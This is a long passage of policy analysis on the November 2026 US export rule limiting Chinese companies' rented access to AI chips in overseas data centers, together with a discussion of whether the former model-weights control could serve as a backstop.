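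In November 2026 BIS adopted a test closer to the one in the Iran case. Its new data center rule, section 744.24, depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets, so BIS no longer has to prove that a provider knew a model was meant for weapons or spying.

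## What the November 2026 rule requires and what it leaves out

Section 744.24 requires a license to export or reexport advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows that the chips will be used in a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same threshold applies to access by companies headquartered in Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

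A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. It excludes chips for companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. If the Singaporean company in the Malaysian example orders another 1,000 H100s to rent to the Hangzhou company, its supplier has to satisfy both parts of the rule.

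According to BIS's press release, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department ordered and wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Although BIS did not write the rule, it still has to interpret it, decide on licenses and catch violators.

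The government also skipped the usual round of public comment before issuing the rule. It cited ECRA as its authority to issue the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and may change later, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027.

### Who needs the license

Suppose a server maker ships 2,000 Nvidia B200s to a data center in Norway. The server maker needs a license if the operator has mentioned that a developer in Beijing will rent half of them, but not if the operator has only European customers at the time. If the operator rents 1,000 of the chips to the Beijing developer six months later, the operator itself needs a license, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in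 the original export, such as one who bought the chips second-hand.

The control covers "direct or indirect" access, so it still applies when the Beijing developer rents through a Singaporean reseller, if the operator knows about the developer. It also covers computing done "for" a Chinese company, so an engineering firm in Oslo that trained a model on the developer's behalf could bring the data center under the rule. It is less clear whether the control applies when a cloud company runs a Chinese developer's published model for its own customers and pays the developer a share of the revenue, as Moonshot has arranged for K3. The cloud company could argue that the computing is for its customers.

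The rule covers both training and inference. BIS wrote that it wants to deny access to computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models.

US law applies to a chip in Norway, even one made in Taiwan, under the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The November rule keeps that worldwide scope for advanced chips. The November rule also limits the *de minimis* exemption, which normally leaves foreign-made products outside the EAR if they contain only a small share of controlled American parts. A company that builds American chips into a larger foreign system cannot use the exemption if it knows about a prohibited use.

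### How much computing the threshold allows

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips.

A data center can provide up to 757 H100s without a license. In practice, servers have eight chips each, so the limit is 94 full servers.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip sold in racks of 72, has a TPP of about 40,000, so four racks total 11.5 million, just under the threshold. The GB300 does about 15 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, so three racks exceed the threshold.

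This difference matters because developers do much of their training with 16-bit numbers, and the GB300 processes those no faster than the GB200. A customer that stays within the limit gets about 750 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second from H100s but only 500 quadrillion from GB300s. The limit is therefore tighter for the newest chips than it looks, at least for training.

What can a developer do with 758 H100s? DeepSeek reported that it used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. Its H800s did arithmetic as fast as H100s, so the same training would take about

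2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,678 hours, or 153 days.

DeepSeek had 2,048 chips and would have needed less than two months. Using one fewer H100 barely changes the training time, so a customer could still train a model like V3 in about five months without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. But V3 is two years old, and a run of the size estimated for Moonshot's K3 would take about two years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

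The Hangzhou company could avoid the rule more easily by cutting its order from 1,000 H100s to 757. Its three-month training run would then take about four months. A threshold based on the number of chips limits how fast a customer can work, but some customers can accept the delay.

The Biden administration had been more generous to small buyers in other countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule for amounts of computing too low to pose a significant security risk. Each eligible buyer would have been able to receive, and own, chips with a total TPP of 26.9 million every year, or about 1,700 H100s. The new limit is less than half as high and does not grow from year to year, but it applies to companies that the United States trusts much less.

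### One customer or all of them together?

The wording leaves some doubt about whether Chinese customers' computing power is counted separately or together. In one sentence of its explanation, BIS refers to a significant volume of computing power going to "an entity" headquartered in China, but elsewhere it refers to "companies". If a data center in Osaka had ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each, no customer would come close to the threshold, but together they would use nearly 16 million TPP.

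Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to a data center's total, and advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator would probably count all its Chinese customers together. If the limit does work that way, a developer gains nothing by splitting its order among several accounts in the same data center, and a large customer may use up the allowance before a small one can rent anything.

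An operator also has to count its "linked data centers" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The large cloud companies run many of their data centers this way, so they will have trouble counting each building separately.

Unrelated smaller sites each seem to get their own allowance. A developer could rent 700 H100s from one company in Japan and 700 from another in Norway, and neither company would exceed the limit. Even a single operator with five truly separate sites could offer a customer up to 3,785 H100s, although BIS might well call this evasion if the operator had split the sites for that purpose.

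This works much better for experiments and serving users than for a large training run. Reinforcement learning is a less clear case, because a developer that sends updated weights to several sites has arguably linked the data centers itself. But each landlord sees only its own part and may not know the others exist.

### The exception for recommendation systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommendation systems to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempted commercial ones from section 744.24 because, in its view, they "do not pose the same national security threat."

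ByteDance and Alibaba probably benefit most from the exception. Both run huge recommendation systems, and both are among the Chinese companies that reportedly rent the most computing power for language models. Recommendation systems and language models can run on the same Nvidia chips, so someone has to establish what the chips are being used for. BIS had avoided that problem elsewhere by looking at where a customer is headquartered.

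An operator that rents out bare-metal servers does not ordinarily see what a customer runs on them. ByteDance could rent 5,000 chips in good faith for TikTok's recommendations, then use them for a language model at night or after a change of plan. Patterns of use would give some clues, since the load from a service for users tends to vary with the time of day, while the load from a long training run stays steady. But training a large recommendation model also keeps many chips busy for long periods. An operator that wants to rely on the exception would be wise to get the customer's promise in writing and a right to check, but it would still depend heavily on the customer's honesty.

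### Ninety days for existing rentals

Section 744.24 also applies to chips delivered before November 19. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries*, puts the deadline at around February 17, 2027. An operator taking on such a customer for the first time needs the license before it starts.

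A customer with a large cluster can do a lot of training in ninety days. If the 15,000 Blackwell chips that Tencent reportedly gained access to through Datasection are all on one network and run at 40 percent utilization, they could finish five training runs of K3's estimated size before the deadline. Developers therefore have a reason to bring forward any training they had planned for the spring.

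The compliance period is rather short for operators. They have to obtain the license by the deadline, not just apply for it, and BIS has never processed this kind of application before. The comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to fix any problems the comments reveal.

The penalty for missing the deadline is also odd. BIS says that operators who continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". It does not mention fines there, though violations of the EAR normally carry them. One explanation is that BIS doubts whether it can punish an operator for continuing to do with its own chips what it was doing before. Denying the operator more chips is much safer legally. That would seriously threaten a growing cloud company, but not one that already has all the chips it wants.

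Under case-by-case review, BIS could approve some of these rentals. BIS is stricter about purchases by Chinese companies abroad, for which the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register kept a presumption of denial. So a Malaysian subsidiary of the Hangzhou company still has little hope of buying 1,000 H100s, but a data center operator can at least make a case for renting them to it. If BIS attached conditions to these licenses, such as usage reports and a duty to cut the customer off on request, it would create much of the supervised rental system that Egan and Heim proposed. If it refused nearly all applications, the rule would in effect ban rentals of more than 757 H100s.

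### Licenses for five countries

The second requirement applies to shipments of any size, so a supplier needs a license to send even one covered chip to a Malaysian company, wherever that company's customers are. BIS chose the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

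Trade statistics give some reason to worry about Malaysia and Indonesia. By value, China records 75 times as many servers arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, according to Nanos and colleagues. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers, but the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many contain AI chips. This is evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't show how much computing power Chinese companies rent in those countries.

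American companies do not need this license for their own data centers as long as the supplier files monthly reports, but section 744.24 still applies to them. Amazon could bring 1,000 H100s to its own site in Malaysia without a license under the five-country requirement, but it would need a license under section 744.24 if it planned to rent them all to Tencent.

A Chinese company cannot easily use the exclusion by setting up an American subsidiary. RiCloud AI, for example, is based in San Jose, California, but its parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen. RiCloud might count as an American-headquartered company on a literal reading of the exclusion, but the older headquarters test would still require a license for it to install chips in Malaysia because of its parent.

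### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not require a license to rent chips in the United States to a Chinese company, however many the company rents, so it would not require one if RiCloud kept the chips in San Jose. Only an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad triggers the requirement, and a delivery within the United States is none of these. BIS says that section 744.24 applies to data centers "wherever located", which could be read to include California, but it also describes the control as one on "overseas" data centers.

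RiCloud may be a real example of this gap. According to Faisal, a CBS News investigation found that Nvidia had been selling RiCloud some of its most advanced chips and listed the company as a preferred partner. The US government has not accused RiCloud of wrongdoing, and the investigation does not show who uses the company's servers or whether those users log in from China.

The rule may set an indirect limit. If an American cloud company links its Virginia and Malaysian sites, the computing power it provides to Chinese customers from Virginia might count toward the total for both. The company could then need a license to send more chips to Malaysia. It could avoid this by keeping the sites separate, and a company with no foreign data centers would not be affected.

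The table shows how both requirements apply to six ways of supplying the Hangzhou company, assuming that the suppliers know who the customer is and have no other Chinese customers.

| Rental | License under section 744.24? | License under the five-country requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean owner orders 1,000 new H100s for Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean owner orders 700 new H100s for Malaysia | No | Yes |
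| American cloud company orders 1,000 for its own site in Malaysia | Yes | No, with monthly reports |
| Norwegian owner has rented out 1,000 in Norway since 2025 | Yes, by the February deadline | No |
| Two unconnected owners in Japan rent out 500 each | Probably not | No |
| Owner in Virginia rents out 1,000 | No | No |

The Virginia rental is the largest gap in the law because such rentals have no upper limit. Closing it would take a new statute, such as the Remote Access Security Act, or a much broader reading of the word "export". Chinese developers may not make much use of the gap, because American officials can visit the building and Oracle reportedly gave up its lease to Tencent under political pressure alone.

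### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. A lot of money depends on whether those assertions are correct. If suppliers already needed a license to deliver chips for such rentals, many companies broke the law while believing they were following it.

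The obvious basis for such a claim is the headquarters test. BIS says in the rule that suppliers already need a license to ship advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China, and it used the same word in its May 31 guidance (BIS, 2026). Most of the industry had assumed that a chip was for the company that received it. But "for" could also refer to the company that would use the chip, in which case a Singaporean owner who ordered 1,000 H100s to rent to the Hangzhou company needed a license all along.

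A shipment of computers to Malaysia could have needed a license because of the intended tenant, even if the later rental needed none. BIS's old letters on cloud computing do not completely rule this out. BIS said in them that giving a customer access to a computer was not an export, but it did not address whom a shipment of computers was for.

Still, the broad reading has serious problems. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, says flatly that export controls did not previously stop data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips could not be sent without a license. In May 2025, BIS warned providers about training models for Chinese companies only where the providers knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence. It would hardly have needed that condition if every shipment for a Chinese tenant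 already required a license.

The November rule makes the broad reading harder for BIS to defend. In it, BIS describes the restrictions as new and sets a threshold, which the headquarters test does not have. If the broad reading were right, a supplier would already have needed a license to deliver a single H100 for a Chinese tenant, and BIS would have had little reason to exempt the first 757 in a rule meant to tighten the controls. A company facing a penalty could also argue that BIS never gave it fair warning, since the letters were public and BIS had asked for comments in 2023 on whether to regulate the practice at all.

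BIS's position is much stronger where the tenant did more than rent, as Alibaba apparently did when it financed Megaspeed's racks.

The uncertainty already affects operators who want to meet the February deadline. To apply for a license, an operator must tell BIS that it has been supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. If BIS takes the broad view, the application is also evidence of a past violation. Some operators may decide it is safer to drop their Chinese customers quietly.

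### The first two weeks

Suppliers reacted quickly to the rule. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Dell and Supermicro had told buyers there that their orders would not arrive. The Financial Times cited three people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia declined to comment. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

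Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans for related projects. If operators with Chinese tenants want to sell their Nvidia chips, the rule limits their choice of buyer. The five-country requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a Malaysian operator needs a license to sell its servers to another company in Malaysia. But a buyer headquartered in the United States can use the exclusion, so American cloud companies that want more capacity in Johor may be able to get it cheaply.

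SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled cloud business is large for a rule that was about two weeks old, but it is less than twice the value of Oracle's canceled lease to Tencent. The delayed business may also come back once suppliers have their licenses. The same firm's figure of at least $11 billion for 2026 comes from trade statistics and leaves out chips that stay in Malaysia for rental, so it is not a second estimate of this loss.

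The rule may not be responsible for all of this. It came out days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, when the Megaspeed investigation was already making banks and suppliers nervous about any customer in Southeast Asia with Chinese connections. Even without the rule, a lender might have frozen a loan because of the reports of 50,000 missing chips.

### How BIS could enforce it

The basic facts of a violation should be fairly easy to prove. A rental contract normally states how many chips the customer gets, and multiplying that number by the performance of each chip gives the total computing power. The location of the customer's headquarters is usually public. BIS also requires data centers and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers, so an operator that never asked will find it harder to claim it didn't know.

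A determined customer can still use a shell company to hide its identity, and BIS cannot count the chips in a rental it has not found. It also cannot inspect a data center in Johor without Malaysia's help. To secure such help under the rule, the Commerce Department says it will consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

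These threats are more believable against a company than against a country. Adding one data center operator to the Entity List would do little harm to the United States, while restricting imports from Malaysia or cutting off its chip supply would also hurt the American companies that have built data centers there. Malaysia has told its operators to comply, but Singapore said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls. Both governments have much more reason to act against large, visible violations than to look for a customer that has rented 800 chips under someone else's name.

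## Whether controls on trained models could serve as a backstop

A company that rents chips under someone else's name still has to bring its trained model home. If BIS misses the rental, it could in principle still require a license to send the model weights to China. BIS created a general control of this kind in January 2025 and removed it 22 months later without ever enforcing it.

### What the control covered

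BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which is about five times the estimate for Moonshot's K3 and a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. BIS chose this threshold because people around the world already had copies of smaller models.

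Sending such weights to another country required a license, though an exception usually removed this requirement for recipients headquartered in one of 18 allied countries. For other recipients, BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restrictions the first of their kind.

BIS also used a new version of the foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models trained abroad. The rule treated a data center as a factory, its AI chips as the equipment and the weights as the product. If the Hangzhou company had trained a large enough model on H100s in Malaysia, it would have needed an American license to download the model. Further training on Huawei chips would not have lifted the control. On paper, the control even covered a model trained in Shanghai on Nvidia chips and sent to Beijing.

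The biggest exemption was for models with published weights. BIS knew of no published model that had reached 10²⁶ operations, and it thought the benefits to small companies and researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer could also train a published model with up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ more operations and keep the result private without bringing it under the control, though BIS's explanation of the rule gave the limit as 2 × 10²⁵.

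The threshold could also rise, because BIS exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. Efficient Chinese models would not have raised it much. If K3 really took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, matching it would take no more than that, so the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶.

BIS counted operations more strictly when a developer trained a model on another model's answers. If more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A fairly small Chinese model could therefore have crossed the threshold if it was trained on a large American model's answers.

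The table applies these rules to models that the Hangzhou company might train in Malaysia.

| Model | License needed to bring the weights to Hangzhou? |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations, private | No, it is below the threshold |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, private | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, published | No |
| Published model of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, plus 2 × 10²⁵ of private training | No, although the total is above 10²⁶ |
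| 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on answers from a private model that took 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The company could also have left a private model on the Malaysian servers and used it over the network from Hangzhou. BIS placed no new restrictions on that, because the weights would not have moved.

### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS added a red flag to its compliance guidance for companies that rent out computing power. If a customer headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allied countries was training a model above the threshold, the provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

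BIS wrote this guidance mainly for data centers in the United States. It gave the example of a foreign company's American subsidiary that trains a model on an American provider's chips, receives the weights, and might pass them to its parent. A provider could apparently comply by telling the customer about the rules, which would not have stopped a customer determined to ignore them.

The rule put stronger duties on chip owners. To receive chips without a license under the exception, a company in an allied country had to certify that it would not rent anyone headquartered outside the group enough computing power to train a controlled model. Owners elsewhere could apply for approval as a "validated end user" to receive large numbers of chips. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that these owners also needed BIS's permission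 before renting out chips for such a training run. With these conditions, BIS could have stopped the Hangzhou company before it had any weights to download.

### How the control ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the weights control legally remained in effect. GAO noted that the department had announced a plan to repeal the rule but had not yet repealed it. GAO also found that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

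BIS finally removed ECCN 4E091 in the November 2026 rule, Morrison Foerster reports. The new rule contains no replacement for it.

### Moving a terabyte

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, which is another word for weights, and the developer stores each in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. On a connection that carries one gigabit a second, the download takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours.

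Over a ten-gigabit line, the transfer would take about 13 minutes. Developers can often store each weight in half a byte with little loss of quality, which would halve both transfer times. An investigator who learns of a large training run on the day it ends would probably be too late to stop the transfer.

Mistakes are also hard to undo. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for license applications partly because weights are so easy to copy that a single leak would be hard to contain.

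In the Malaysian example, the exporter is the Chinese customer. The data center only provides the connection, and the engineers who start the download are in Hangzhou, where American investigators cannot question them. BIS could put their employer on the Entity List, but it already cannot buy the best American chips. The threat of listing would matter more to a company with a large business abroad, such as ByteDance.

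BIS would also have to prove that the developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations and that the chips were American. Chinese developers rarely publish enough to establish either, as the dispute over K3 shows.

A violation could still cause trouble for the developer later. American companies generally may not deal in an item they know was exported illegally, so American cloud companies would have to refuse to host the model. That would hurt a developer that wanted to sell a private model abroad, but it would not stop the developer from using the model in China.

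### Published models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published the weights of leading models, so the control would not have applied to those models at any size. A developer that already planned to publish its weights could post them from Malaysia and then download them in Hangzhou.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called publishing a model an "escape hatch" and warned that the rule gave countries outside the allied group a reason to favor open models. The same incentive would apply to Chinese developers. That is an odd result for Washington, because a published model is available to anyone, including the Chinese military.

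Exempting published models leaves out a large part of the market. A 2026 Lawfare article reports that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. OpenRouter's users are not typical of all AI users, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

Removing the exemption would not help much either. BIS would then have to stop a Chinese company from posting a model file online and, once it was posted, stop people who had broken no rule from copying it.

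The exemption would matter less if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described a Financial Times report that Beijing was considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models. But the draft that China's ministries released in October would automatically grant export licenses to companies that publish their models, so Beijing seems willing to let publication continue.

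### Could the data center hold the weights back?

Since BIS can hardly enforce a rule against the customer, it could instead require the data center operator to get a license before letting the customer transfer a controlled model off its servers.

The operator would first have to know that a model was above the threshold. It could keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed. At 40 percent utilization, 8,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ operations in about a year. But the total would miss any training the customer did elsewhere, and a customer that used the chips to run models for users could reach the same total without training anything. The operator would also have to recognize the weights when they left. On bare-metal servers it sees only encrypted traffic, so it would have to hold back every large transfer until BIS had decided.

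Such a duty would also expose customers' secrets. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that BIS's reviews of data centers would force applicants to reveal who rents their computing power and even the architecture of the underlying models.

A limit on outgoing data would be simpler, because the operator would only have to measure how much data leaves the data center. Engineers who supervise a training run mostly need logs and test results, which are small. If an operator let a customer send out 4 gigabytes a day, the customer would need 250 days to send out a one-terabyte model.

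For this to work, every connection would have to pass through equipment that the operator controls, so the customer could not have a private line. The operator would also have to stop people from carrying drives out of the data center, since a one-terabyte model fits on a single portable drive.

The limit would not work for a customer that also serves users from the same chips. At four bytes per token, a service that produces 250 billion tokens a day sends out a terabyte of text daily, and the customer could hide the weights in that traffic. Even a customer under a strict limit could have its model write training data for a second model in China. Ten billion tokens of answers take up 40 gigabytes, which the customer could send out in ten days under the limit. The second model would probably be weaker, but the customer would still keep some of the benefit of the rental.

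Few developers would accept a strict limit, since they rent the chips to train a model they can take home. In practice, such a limit would be close to a ban on renting chips for training.

A control on model weights might also work by making law-abiding providers more cautious, which would require very little technology. A provider would add an export clause to its contract, ask what the customer planned to do with the model, and refuse large training runs if it did not like the answer. Amazon or Microsoft would probably do this to avoid any risk of aiding a violation, but a provider that depends on one Chinese customer, as Megaspeed apparently did, would have much less reason to.

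### What it would add to the November rule

Outside the United States, a control on model weights would now add little when operators know who their customers are. An operator already needs a license to give a Chinese company more than about 758 H100s, and a cluster of that size would take more than ten years to reach the control's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a shell company has deceived the operator about who the customer is, the operator has no reason to withhold the weights either. BIS could lower the threshold to cover smaller models, but many more companies would then need licenses, and published models would still be exempt.

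The control would be more useful for data centers inside the United States, where the November rule sets no limit on rentals to Chinese companies. Although renting out a chip in Virginia sends nothing abroad, downloading a model from there to Hangzhou sends the model abroad, so BIS might be able to require a license for the download without a new law. The provider could also easily be taken to court in the United States.

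BIS would still have to decide who the exporter is. By the reasoning of its 2009 letter, the exporter is normally neither the provider nor the foreign customer. However, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. A new rule could settle the question by making the provider responsible.

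BIS could also attach conditions to its new licenses for overseas rentals. If it approved a large rental in Malaysia, for example, it could require the operator to report when training finished or to keep the model's weights in the data center.

### Who wants the control back

Little has been written since May 2025 about reviving controls on model weights to deal with rented chips, and there seems to be no prominent proposal to do so. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want the government to have power over the use of chips, which would apply earlier in the process and wouldn't depend on stopping the transfer of a file.

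The debate about controlling models is now mostly about American ones. The Commerce Department's 2026 letter to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows that the government can restrict particular models without ECCN 4E091, at least when an American company holds the weights. The Lawfare article accepts that controls on a model with strong hacking abilities could be justified, but warns against copying the chip controls, which it says failed to give the United States a lasting lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the chip controls on similar grounds, noting that they limited Chinese companies' computing power without stopping DeepSeek from releasing a strong model cheaply.

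Washington is also considering sanctions against Chinese developers accused of improperly training on American models' answers, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Those sanctions would depend on where a developer got its training data, so they would not cover a model that the Hangzhou company trained in Malaysia on public text.
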